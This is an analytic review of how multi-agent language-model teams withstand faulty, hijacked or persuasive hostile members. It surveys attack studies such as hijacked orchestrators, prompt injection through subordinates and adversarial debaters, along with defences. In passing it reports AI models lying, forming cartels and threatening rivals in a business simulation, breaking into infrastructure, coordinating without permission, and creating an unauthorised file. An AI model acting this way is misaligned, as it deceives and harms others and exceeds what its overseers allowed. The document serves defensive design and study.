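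The obvious remedy is to include bad teammates in training. In 2020, Lin and colleagues proposed treating every agent as a potential adversary during training, so that its teammates learn to react. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but it has not yet published results showing how well this works.

Training a model to be wary of other agents may also lead it to mistreat them. Anderson reports that after Anthropic introduced training to make Claude resist adversarial agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened its rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to a combination of that training and training specific to business tasks. It left out both for Claude Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. Because Anthropic removed both, it is hard to tell how much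 of the problem came from teaching the model to be wary.

The agents at OpenAI may instead have cooperated because they had learned more generally that other agents are useful for difficult tasks. Anderson notes that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, and says it would help to know whether they had received similar subagent training. He would be less worried if subagent training explained most of the behaviour, presumably because developers could then change that training without changing how models learn to pursue goals in general.

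Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training a group of language-model agents together on one reward, replacing one of them with a faulty or hostile agent, and measuring how much the group's performance fell. They would also run the test on the same models as they were before joint training. If performance fell much more in the jointly trained group, co-adaptation would be the likely reason.

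A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests a team meeting its first hostile partner after training has ended, although one may exist. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers a related case. In social deduction games, some players secretly work against the others, so hostile players are part of the game from the beginning.

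### Possibility and rate

In the StarCraft experiments, a team could win 99.8 percent of its games when every member did its job and almost none when one member did not. For any kind of team, a score earned only with sound teammates doesn't measure how the team performs with a bad one. A purchasing department of language-model agents could therefore choose the right supplier in a thousand test cases and still fail when one agent goes bad. Nothing about language models rules this out, and a department in which only one agent makes payments already has one of the conditions that made the StarCraft teams fragile.

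The failure rates, however, varied a great deal even within reinforcement learning. With the same units on the same map, changing the training method raised the share of games won under distorted observations from 9 to 66 percent. An attack that disrupted simulated battles drew away only one robot out of ten. Rates that vary this much between similar teams cannot give a reliable estimate for agents that learn differently, communicate in words and do office work.

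A single language model's failure rate can also vary greatly. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models would break into infrastructure during the same kind of cybersecurity test. The tendency could drop by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This suggests that a failure rate depends on the whole system, including its instructions and safeguards, and that a company would have to measure the rate on the system it uses. However, the test covered harmful actions by agents, so it does not measure how a team copes with a bad teammate.

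## Finding the members on which the whole system depends

A company that wants to know which of its agents could bring down the purchasing department can start with two graphs. The message graph is a drawing of the system's topology. The authority graph shows who can pay, delete records, deploy software or delegate work. For a department in which the coordinator acts as orchestrator, they might look like this:

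| Member | Message partners | What it can do without anyone's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 6 | Assign tasks, start and stop other agents |
| Reader | 1 | Write prices and account numbers into the supplier file |
| Checker | 1 | Mark a supplier as confirmed |
| Each assessor | 1 | Cast one vote out of three |
| Payer | 1 | Send money |

In the message graph, only the coordinator stands out, and the payer looks no more important than an assessor.

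A person can find the members whose absence would stop the work by deleting each one from the message graph in turn and checking whether a request for chairs can still lead to an order. The work stops without the coordinator, the reader, the checker or the payer, but can continue after the loss of any one assessor. Finding the members that could do harm means listing, for each irreversible action in the authority graph, the smallest group that could bring it about. If one member can bring about such an action alone, the department has a single point of failure. With seven agents and 21 possible pairs, a person can do both checks by hand.

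The authority graph has to include indirect routes. If the payer takes account numbers from the supplier file, the reader can redirect a payment without exchanging a message with the payer. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents that chain actions across several services can assemble privileges that nobody explicitly granted to any one person or program. Outsiders can also attack a member they cannot contact directly, by going through other members. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, reached highly privileged agents this way in 40 to 78 percent of attempts on three common frameworks.

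A member can also be critical because it is the only one that sees the original evidence. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested two commercial coding tools in which a strong orchestrator had to delegate its reading to a weaker model. In Claude Code, the combination's error rate was within 1.1 percentage points of the weaker model's and 10.6 points above that of the orchestrator alone. In Codex, the weaker model got 58 of 180 facts wrong and the combination got 44 wrong, although the orchestrator made almost no errors when it read the documents itself. The test covered only one kind of document, with one run per task, but it suggests that the department's reader matters more than its modest permissions imply, because the other members all work from the prices it extracts.

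The graphs produce a shortlist of members to worry about, but don't show how much damage each would do. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) injected errors into teams that answered questions and compared several ways of predicting the effect. The simplest method, which used a single number, produced rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.27 with the measured effects, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. A model of how errors pass between agents reached 0.83 to 0.85. Its average error in predicting the size of the effect was only slightly lower, at 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.27 to 0.29. Such a model may therefore help a company decide which weaknesses to fix first, but not estimate how much damage each would do.

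### Random losses and targeted ones

Nobody can check every pair by hand in a network of thousands of agents. Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, describes how many members a large network can lose before it breaks into small separate groups.

Let K be the mean squared number of connections per member, divided by the mean number. If you follow a randomly chosen connection, you arrive at a member with K connections on average, because busy members sit at the end of more connections. One of these is the connection you came by, so K − 1 lead onward. After a random fraction f of the members has disappeared, on average (1 − f)(K − 1) of the onward connections still lead to someone. As long as this number is above 1, each step reaches more than one further member and the network keeps one large connected group. The network therefore falls apart at a critical fraction of

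f = 1 − 1/(K − 1)

Cohen, Erez, ben-Avraham and Havlin published this result in 2000. In a large network with connections placed at random and an average of four per member, the mean squared number of connections is 4² + 4 = 20. Dividing that by the average gives K = 5, so the network survives until 75 percent of its members are gone.

"Survives" here means only that one large group still exists. In the same network, after a random half of the members are gone, about a fifth of those remaining are already cut off from the main group.

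The result also depends on the losses being random. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) studied scale-free networks, in which most members have few connections and a handful have very many. These networks tolerate random failures unusually well but are extremely vulnerable to an attacker who removes the best-connected members. In *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, Crucitti, Latora and colleagues found the same contrast when they measured how efficiently the remaining members could reach one another.

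A star, in which one hub connects to 100 other members, is the extreme case. The random loss of one member hits the hub about 1 percent of the time, but an attacker who can choose the target can break the star every time. The formula fails here because it assumes a big network in which no single member matters that much. The hub makes K large, about 50, which would give a critical fraction of 98 percent, even though removing the hub alone is enough. The purchasing department is also a star, but it has only seven members, so a random fault hits the coordinator one time in seven.

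Percolation theory can also understate the danger. In the review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, Albert and Barabási consider only how removing members and connections affects robustness, and note that real robustness almost always depends on what happens over time as well. A hijacked coordinator stays in the network and keeps sending instructions, and how far those spread has to be analyzed separately.

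Losing a member can also overload the others. In a 2002 model by Motter and Lai, each member carries a load equal to the number of shortest routes that pass through it, and has a capacity somewhat above its normal load. When a member fails, traffic takes other routes, which may push other members past their capacity, and their failure diverts more traffic. Motter and Lai found that where loads are very unequal, removing a single heavily loaded member can set off a cascade that destroys much of the network.

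Suppose a larger department had three checkers, each handling 40 offers an hour with a capacity of 50. If one stops, the other two face 60 offers an hour each and both fail, although the department initially lost only a third of its checkers. For language-model agents, the limit may be the amount of text rather than the number of requests. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) notes that a supervising agent may invent or omit critical details when it condenses a single input of more than 200,000 characters. An overloaded checker might therefore keep approving suppliers with no sign that it has stopped reading their offers properly.

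### Which structures withstand a faulty agent

Network theory treats members as points that are either present or missing. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested structures with actual language models. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing multi-agent systems, without telling the other agents.

| Structure | Systems (number of agents) | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final result | Average drop in score |
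|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT (5), Self-collaboration (3) | Programmer | Tester | 23.7 points |
| Flat | Camel (2), SPP (2 to 5) | Assistant or programmer | User or general assistant | 10.5 points |
| Hierarchical | MAD (3), AgentVerse (4) | Debater or solver | Judge or critic | 5.5 points |

The four tasks were writing code, solving maths problems with hidden traps, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two texts was better. To create the faults, Huang and colleagues either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job, or intercepted its messages and inserted errors, by default into a fifth of the lines. The three structures ranked in the same order with both methods and both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

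The exact figures are less certain than the ranking. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the hierarchical systems under the two methods, but doesn't explain why they differ from the 5.5 in the main results. Only two systems represent each structure, and they differ in size, roles and instructions. The task mattered about as much as the structure. The average drop was 22.6 points for code and 4.7 for translation.

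Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical systems did well because the agent at the top sees several answers to the same question and can compare them. If so, the benefit comes from having several answers and a sound judge, and a hierarchy alone won't provide it. The department's three assessors would offer this protection, but its single reader wouldn't, because the coordinator has no second reading to compare.

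In these main experiments, the faulty agent was always a subordinate, never the judge or the agent that gave the final result, so they don't show that a hierarchy can survive a bad orchestrator. In a smaller test on code, Huang and colleagues compared roles within two systems, neither of them hierarchical. Camel scored 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty user, the agent that gives the assistant its instructions. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. The more senior role did more damage in both systems, but the test had 164 coding problems, so each gap comes to only seven or eight problems.

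Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion about hierarchies. They dropped, delayed, shortened or altered the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. Across more than 29,000 runs with newer models, the flat system completed 53.0 percent of its tasks under these faults, compared with 3.3 percent for the linear system and 3.2 percent for the hierarchical one.

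The contradiction mostly disappears when the systems are compared by their connections rather than their labels. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, the hierarchical system had one supervisor and one worker, so the evidence had only one route to the final decision. The flat system was a chain with an extra link that carried the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the decision. When the ordinary message with the evidence was lost, this second route raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced anything, the difference was less than one point. In a follow-up test, the flat system failed all 18 runs when the same fault affected both routes.

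So knowing that a system is hierarchical doesn't help much in judging how robust it is. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) likewise calls the direct evidence on hierarchy in such teams contradictory. A more useful check is whether each piece of information the final decision needs has a second route that avoids the suspect member.

For this kind of fault, the choice of model matters less than the structure of the system. Switching to another of the three models rescued 0.2 to 4.5 percent of failed runs, while switching to the flat structure rescued 19 to 27 percent. But the flat structure's extra route did little to reduce failures that gave no warning, such as a message that arrived with part of the evidence missing. These made up 17.6 percent of runs in the linear system and 16.6 percent in the flat one.

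Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied a milder threat, random failure. In each round of discussion, every agent had the same probability p of giving a random answer, and after three rounds the majority decided. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at error rate p, its resilience is

R = (1/F(0)) ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

An R of 0.8 means that, averaged over all error rates from none to total, the team keeps 80 percent of its normal accuracy.

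Resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links, but adding more helped fairly little once the team was well designed. On hard maths problems, the *ResMAS* design method scored 0.813 with 10 agents and 10 links, and 0.853 with 20 agents and 60 links. Of two teams of equal size, the one built around a single centre was less resilient. In an example network that *ResMAS* produced, every agent had the same number of links.

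These results fit the mathematics of random removal and share its limitation. Random wrong answers tend to scatter, so they rarely outvote the right one, but agents that share a flaw, or an attacker who picks which member to corrupt, would produce wrong answers that agree. Adding members can also make a system worse when an orchestrator has to choose between them. *MonoScale* (2026) found that adding poor workers could sharply reduce the performance of an orchestrator running on a strong model, because the orchestrator sent them tasks they could not do. Giving it practice tasks, so that it could learn which workers were reliable, prevented the decline.

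### When the orchestrator is the bad member

In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on both the debaters and the orchestrator. Five agents debated a question, and the orchestrator handed out the task, read the replies and gave the final answer. The researchers measured what share of the answers that were correct without an attack became wrong under one. With GPT-4o, the share was 14.8 percent with one bad debater, 28.3 percent with three debaters promoting the same wrong answer, and 100 percent with a bad orchestrator.

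To get that last figure, Liu and colleagues instructed the orchestrator to ignore the debate and return a wrong answer they had chosen. The test, which they describe as a baseline for direct control, doesn't measure how easily an outsider could hijack an orchestrator, but it shows that five sound debaters can't protect the system if nothing they produce can block the final answer.

Better models reduce the harm that bad debaters do. When three debaters colluded, the share of spoiled answers fell to 6.9 percent with GPT-5 and 3.3 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Liu and colleagues don't report results for the orchestrator attack on the newer models, but smarter debaters could hardly help when the orchestrator ignores them.

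A sound orchestrator, however, can defend the system. In one of the test cases, three of the five debaters had retrieved forged documents and named the wrong person. The orchestrator compared the evidence and gave the right name, although a majority vote would have got it wrong. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) adds that when only the orchestrator has a complete view of the system, a compromised subordinate knows too little to do much damage. But as Liu and colleagues describe that work, hidden instructions could still reach the orchestrator through a subordinate that processed data. Concentrating knowledge and authority in one member therefore protects the system against the others but makes that member a better target.

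Orchestrators also fail without any attacker. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined records of debates that went wrong. Of the 1,702 with a coordination failure, 1,379 involved a moderator, supervisor or final selection step that chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or made an error worse. This is partly a matter of definition, because such agents exist to make choices and resolve conflicts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs back to their origin. In 20 percent of the failures of one system, CaptainAgent, the manager had given the group the wrong task. If a coordinator writes "forty chairs" instead of "four hundred", the department will buy too few chairs even if every other agent follows its instructions correctly.

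### Limiting what one member can do

Limiting what the coordinator or payer can do alone is easier than guaranteeing that neither will ever go bad, and the authority graph shows where to put the limits.

The simplest limit is a narrow permission. The payer might be able to send money only to accounts on a list it cannot edit, and only up to a fixed daily amount. Software outside the language model should enforce this, because an instruction to the model may fail when the model does. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places such a permission check between an agent's plan and its execution, where a mistaken belief can become an irreversible action. A case in *MADBench* shows the risk of unneeded authority. The orchestrator answered a factual question correctly but also created a file, which the task did not authorise. It could not have done so without a tool for creating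 files.

Narrow permissions make a system less flexible. A payer with a daily limit of €5,000 cannot pay €42,000 for four hundred chairs, so a manager has to step in. Someone also has to maintain the list of accounts, and whoever can edit it becomes a critical member. If staff grow tired of exceptions and raise the limit to €50,000, they remove most of the protection.

Requiring a second approval prevents any member from completing a dangerous action alone. Existing systems often lack even an informal version of this check. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) identified 78 records, or 53.1 percent of those examined, in which the orchestrator accepted a result from one subordinate without cross-checking it. The second approver needs its own access to the evidence, because an approver that sees only the reader's summary will confirm whatever price the reader wrote down.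 In *When Messages Go Wrong*, forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence only repeated the error, while fetching the information again from the source could correct it.

The price of a second approval is that the system stops more often. Suppose each approver lets through 1 percent of bad orders and is out of action 2 percent of the time, and that these failures are independent:

| Rule | Bad orders approved | Time when nothing can be approved |
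|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1% | 2% |
| Both of two approvers | 0.01% | 4% |
| Any two of three approvers | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Requiring two out of three approvals looks best, but the company has to run three approvers, and the figures in the middle column are far too optimistic if all three run on the same model. Requiring two out of two also lets one bad approver stop all purchasing.

Each check also takes time and computing power. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* warns that a supervising agent can get stuck in a loop of correcting an agent that doesn't respond, and limits the supervisor to two interventions per subtask. Checking only when something looks wrong uses less of both. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, fetching evidence again only after it failed a check, instead of every time, cut the system's web requests by 13 to 15 percent in runs without faults, and success rates stayed the same. But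 this helps only against errors the check can recognise, so for large payments a company may prefer to fetch the invoice again every time.

Approvals don't help if the coordinator crashes, because then there is nothing to approve. A standby coordinator can take over, but a brief search found no study that measures how well this works in language-model teams. The company would have to pay for a second agent that is usually idle, give it an up-to-date record of every open task, and have a rule for deciding when the first coordinator has failed. If the standby takes over too soon, when the first coordinator is merely slow, both may place the order and eight hundred chairs will arrive. The component that applies the rule is also a new single point of failure, although it can be a simple program that hidden instructions can't influence.

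A standby is much less useful against a hijacked coordinator, because the coordinator may seem to be working normally and its notes may pass the attacker's instructions to its replacement. Starting again from the managers' original requests and the bank's records would keep those instructions out, but it would mean repeating several days of work.

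## What one persuasive member does to a group that debates

An assessor in the purchasing department has no credentials and can't pay anyone, so narrower permissions would not restrain a bad one. It has one vote in three, and any further influence comes from what it tells the other two before they vote.

Multi-agent debate is the usual form of such a discussion. Each member first answers the question alone and gives its reasons. In the next round, it reads the other members' answers and reasons and may revise its own. After a fixed number of rounds, often two or three, the majority decides, or a separate agent judges the answers and picks one. Designers hope that members will catch one another's mistakes. But a bad member can take advantage of the debate, because every member is supposed to reconsider its answer in light of what the others wrote.

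### The cost of a vote and the cost of an argument

Suppose the department had five assessors who must choose between two suppliers, only one of which can deliver. Each assessor is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. The majority is right when at least three assessors are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 94.2%

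Now suppose one assessor always votes for the wrong supplier but says nothing. At least three of the other four must be right:

4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 + 0.4096 = 81.9%

Finally, suppose the bad assessor also argues, and talks each correct colleague round with a probability of 0.2. A sound assessor then ends up with the right answer only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time:

4 × 0.64³ × 0.36 + 0.64⁴ = 0.3775 + 0.1678 = 54.5%

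The bad assessor's vote lowers the group's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and its arguments lower it by another 27. The group of five is now much less accurate than a single sound member working alone, who would be right 80 percent of the time. The bad assessor only has to convince about 1.5 percent of its correct colleagues to bring the group below that 80 percent.

Adding members makes up for the bad agent's lost vote but does little to counter its arguments. With nine assessors, the majority is right 94.4 percent of the time if the bad agent stays silent and 68.5 percent if it argues, a difference of 26 points.

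The calculation also assumes that the bad assessor convinces each colleague independently. Colleagues that run on the same model may well be convinced by the same argument. If the argument has the same 0.2 probability of convincing all the correct colleagues and otherwise convinces none, the group is right 65.5 percent of the time (0.8 × 81.9).

A more generous assumption is that discussion also corrects some of the sound assessors' mistakes. But right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one in this group, so discussion would have to correct 80 percent of the wrong answers to make up for losing 20 percent of the right ones. If the members were more accurate to begin with, it would have to correct an even larger share to make up for the same percentage loss.

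### How a hostile member wins the argument

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much one hostile member could sway a debate between language models. Three agents debated for three rounds. The researchers gave one of them a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it after each round to stick to that answer. They used 100 questions from each of four tests and ran every debate five times.

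The table shows how much the majority's accuracy changed between the first round and the last, in percentage points. The hostile agent already gives its wrong answer in the first round, so these figures exclude the effect of its own wrong vote and show only what changes once the agents read one another's responses.

| Model | Common misconceptions | General knowledge | Medical exams | Legal cases |
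|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |

The 27 points in the worked example are therefore realistic for GPT-3.5 but far too high for GPT-4o. During the debate, agreement with the hostile agent rose by 10 to 43 points for the first four models, but fell on every test for GPT-4o.

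Amayuelas and colleagues then made the hostile agent more persuasive. At each step it wrote several arguments for its wrong answer, a second model ranked them by how convincing they were likely to be, and the agent used the top-ranked one. On the misconceptions test, GPT-4o's gain of 2.6 points became a loss of 5.0, and GPT-3.5's loss grew from 25.6 to 32.4. An attacker would need only extra computing time to do this, and the other agents would never see the rejected arguments.

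Extending the debates to as many as nine rounds did not help, and agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Debates with up to six agents were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell from round to round by a similar proportion, much as in the calculation with nine assessors.

A judge can also fall for a persuasive falsehood. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one agent state the truth calmly while another argued for a falsehood in confident, emotional language. The judge often chose the falsehood with high confidence. All five models tested were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the judge came from the same model family as the debaters, so the result may not hold for a stronger or unrelated judge.

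An agent can have more influence than it deserves without being hostile. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models examined photographs of plants and discussed what was wrong with the plants. Grok-4.20-Fast was among the least accurate of the three and changed its verdict in only 1.3 percent of cases. Yet the other two models cited its reasoning 446 times as grounds for changing their verdicts, while Grok cited their reasoning only 27 times. A stubborn assessor with an honest but mistaken view of a supplier could affect the vote much as a hostile one would.

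### Debate that goes wrong without an attacker

Some of the losses in these experiments might have occurred without a hostile agent, because debate alone can lower accuracy. To measure a bad member's effect, researchers need to know how the same group would have done without that member, or without the discussion.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) examines false information in a group with no hostile agent. Three agents followed the same instructions, and none was told to deceive, but one had read a false passage relevant to the question. In the purchasing department, this could be an assessor that has found a false report of a supplier's bankruptcy. For comparison, the researchers had three copies of the same model answer separately, one of them with the false passage, and took a majority vote.

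With one misled agent, the debate was never significantly better than a plain vote for any of the three models, and on questions of moral judgement it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three. Debates like this can look robust because two sound agents outvote the misled one. A plain vote gives the same protection with a fraction of the computation. The sound agents seldom convinced the misled ones. In a further test with groups of five, only 10 to 36 percent of the misled agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

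The misled agent had more chances to win colleagues over because it disagreed with them more often. It contradicted a given colleague in 50 to 93 percent of cases, compared with 7 to 39 percent for a sound agent. It wasn't especially persuasive, since sound agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer no more often than they adopted the answer of any other dissenting colleague.

The others adopted the misled agent's answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17 percent when it spoke first. Some systems take the last speaker's answer as the group's consensus, so a misled agent that speaks last decides the outcome. With one misled agent, voting did better than this rule on the moral questions for every model. Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other models had confirmed to be misleading, so ordinary errors would probably do less damage.

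In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) also left out the false passage. They formed ten different teams of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared the accuracy of each team's vote before and after two rounds of debate on three tests. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, but the largest was a drop from 40 to 28 percent. On school maths, debate helped six of the ten teams.

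A weak but honest member also lowered scores in these results, but only slightly. When one agent running Mistral, by far the weakest of the three models, debated with two GPT-4o mini agents, the team lost between 0.4 and 2.2 points. GPT-3.5 teams lost 20 to 30 points to a hostile member, though the models and questions differ.

Agents in the experiments by Wynn and colleagues were most likely to abandon a right answer when no one else agreed with it. Wu, Li and Li (2025) measured this conformity more closely in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* Their agents debated puzzles in which they had to work out, one character at a time, which characters always tell the truth, which always lie, and which one may do either. An agent that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97 percent of the time. An agent that started in a wrong majority recovered in 34.4 percent of cases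 if it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and in 3.6 percent on the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

One persuasive member can do a lot of damage in a small group. If a hostile assessor in a group of three wins over one colleague, the wrong answer has a majority. The third assessor then faces two opponents, and the one that changed sides is unlikely to change back.

Yet debate greatly improved the results of Wu and colleagues. On puzzles with four characters, the share of groups with a fully correct solution rose from 17 to 69 percent. A stronger supervising model broke ties, which may account for some of the gain, but the individual agents also improved, from 35 to 77 percent. These groups started with few right answers, so debate had few to overturn. An argument about a logic puzzle is also easier to check than one about common sense, because each step either follows or doesn't. Arguments about which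 supplier to choose are probably somewhere in between. An assessor can check the arithmetic in a colleague's argument, but can't as easily check the claim that a supplier "has a reputation for late delivery".

When agents improve after a debate, the improvement may come from having a second chance to think rather than from exchanging arguments. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this with ten copies of the same small model over three rounds. In one condition, the copies read one another's reasons. In another, each copy reviewed only its own answer, and the group voted at the end. On difficult university-level questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 57.3 percent in a single attempt, 60.7 percent after debate and 66.7 percent after reviewing its own work. When the copies read reasons from entirely different questions, they scored 65.0 percent, which was also better than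 with the relevant reasons.

In 74.3 percent of these debates, at least one copy had the right answer at the end, but a different answer often won the vote. The copies adopted the most common answer of the previous round 85.5 percent of the time. In each round, they gave up 12.9 percent of their right answers and corrected 18.9 percent of their wrong ones. The correction rate is higher, but in a group that is right about 60 percent of the time, it applies to fewer answers. Both rates then amount to nearly eight answers in every hundred, so the gains and losses cancel out.

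The debates used almost three times as much text as the isolated reviews. On maths problems, Ministral 3 8B did far worse with debate, scoring 20.7 percent compared with 48.3 percent for isolated review. Its copies abandoned a correct answer 70 percent of the time after reading their peers' responses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the differences between debate and isolated review were not statistically significant.

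### Voting before talking

The simplest protection against a persuasive member is to have everyone vote privately before the discussion and to count those votes. In the example with five assessors, this brings the group's accuracy back up from 54.5 to 81.9 percent, because the bad assessor still votes but can't influence how the others vote.

The experiments by Becker and colleagues support this when only one agent is misled. But when two or all three agents had read the false passage, debate beat the plain vote by up to 24 points for two of the three models. Debate can sometimes correct a misled majority, which a vote can't do, because not every agent that reads a false passage believes it. The better procedure therefore depends on how many members are likely to go wrong at once. The department should count the first votes if a hostile supplier has hijacked one assessor, but it may do better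 to have the assessors debate if all three have read the same misleading offer.

*MediHive*, a system for medical questions, compromises by having its agents answer separately and debate only if too few agree, for instance fewer than 80 percent. With five assessors, the department would skip the debate when four agreed. Because a hostile assessor always dissents, the correct answer would pass without a debate only if all four sound assessors were right, which happens 41 percent of the time. When the correct answer led with fewer votes, the group would still debate, and the hostile assessor could argue against it. The group would be right 61.9 percent of the time, which is better than 54.5 percent but far below the 81.9 percent from counting the first votes.

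A company can also keep the votes from before and after the discussion and send a case to a manager whenever the discussion has changed the result. In the example, this would flag 27 percent of decisions, and the first vote was right in all of them. A manager would soon tire of so many alerts, but their frequency would be a sign that something was wrong with the group.

### Credibility scores

If one assessor is often wrong, the group could learn to give its opinion less weight. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, built a system that does this. Every agent starts with the same score, such as 0.5. After each question, an outside judge rates the team's answer with a reward r between −1 and 1, and the system estimates each agent's contribution c to that answer. It then updates the agent's score:

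new score = old score × (1 + ηcr)

η sets how quickly the scores change. If η is 0.5, an agent's score drops from 0.5 to 0.4 when it contributes 40 percent of a completely wrong answer. After ten such failures its score is about 0.05. A coordinating agent sees the scores when it combines the answers, so an agent with a poor record should have little influence on the result.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five in which three agents were hostile, so an ordinary vote would favour the attackers. In one arrangement, scoring raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on school maths from 23 to about 43 percent. In another, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 65 to 75.5 percent. Scoring didn't help everywhere, and accuracy fell 7 points for one combination of model and task.

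A group with a hostile majority can't tell from its members' opinions alone who is telling the truth. The system succeeded because the judge, GPT-4o mini, was stronger than the agents and supplied that information from outside the group. The purchasing department would have to wait until the chairs arrived, perhaps months later, to learn whether its assessors had chosen well. If it used another language model as judge instead of waiting, a persuasive assessor might persuade the judge too, and the system would reward the assessor for misleading everyone.

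Scoring also relies on an agent's past behaviour to predict what it will do next. That is reasonable for a model with a persistent blind spot, but an outsider can hijack an assessor with a perfect record, and its high score then makes the attack more effective. An attacker could even wait while the assessor builds up credibility on small orders, then exploit that credibility on a large one.

### Evidence and warnings

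A sound member can argue better from outside evidence than from its own opinion alone. In some of the debates run by Becker and colleagues, one of the three agents read a true passage that supported the right answer. On common-sense questions, this produced 48 to 81 percent of the improvement that came from giving the passage to all three. Giving one agent a false passage caused only 25 to 28 percent of the damage that came from giving it to all three. True passages had a smaller advantage on factual questions, and for one model they had none. Still, the results suggest that an assessor with a supplier's real accounts could persuade the group more easily than one with a false rumour.

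The timing of a check also matters. Becker and colleagues added a verifier, an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. The verifier changed 2 to 25 percent of final answers but never improved accuracy, and it made two of the three models worse on moral questions. The researchers attribute this to the verifier coming in after the agents had stated their positions. In the purchasing department, the checker should therefore verify claims about a supplier before the assessors commit to a position.

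Becker and colleagues added one sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting. It did no measurable harm when the passage was true. With only one misled agent, it helped in fewer cases and by 6 to 10 points.

Other approaches have worked less well. Amayuelas and colleagues warned the agents that an adversary might be trying to persuade them, which helped most models but not all. Wynn and colleagues promised the agents a payoff for every correct answer, but the agents still abandoned at least as many right answers, and in many cases more. Becker and colleagues' sentence probably worked better because it told the agents which text to doubt, whereas a reward for being right doesn't help an agent tell who is wrong.

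The wording of an instruction can matter as much as the idea behind it. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* describes a test in which a team leader discussed technical problems with an advisor that gave misleading advice. The outcome depended heavily on the leader's instructions, the task, the number and order of the agents, and even their names. A company that relies on a warning would have to retest it after changing any of these.

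### Stronger models

GPT-4o resisted a hostile agent much better than GPT-3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered from a wrong majority almost ten times as often as Flash-Lite. In the *MADBench* tests by Liu and colleagues, colluding debaters also did far less harm when the group ran on newer models. Most of the other evidence on debate comes from small or old models, so the large losses in those studies are a poor guide to how today's leading models would perform.

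But a stronger model can also be a more persuasive opponent. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disagreements in Reasoning* that persuasion depends less on a model's size than on how it reasons. In their experiments, models that reason at length before answering were harder to persuade, but they were also more persuasive when they shared that reasoning. If a department gave such a model to only one of its assessors, that assessor would be better at its job but more dangerous if somebody hijacked it.

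Multi-agent systems still use small models. Bertalanič and Fortuna chose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters because companies are building teams of cheap models to avoid the cost of a large one. A purchasing department that did this would be using the kind of group that did worst in these experiments.

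## Whether a group can still agree when some members are hostile

In most of the debates above, the researchers' software or a judge counted the votes. If the purchasing department's assessors had to count the votes themselves, they could disagree about which of the two chair suppliers, Alder or Birch, had won, even if nobody's opinion had changed. A hostile assessor might tell one colleague that it votes for Alder and the other that it votes for Birch.

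### The classical limit

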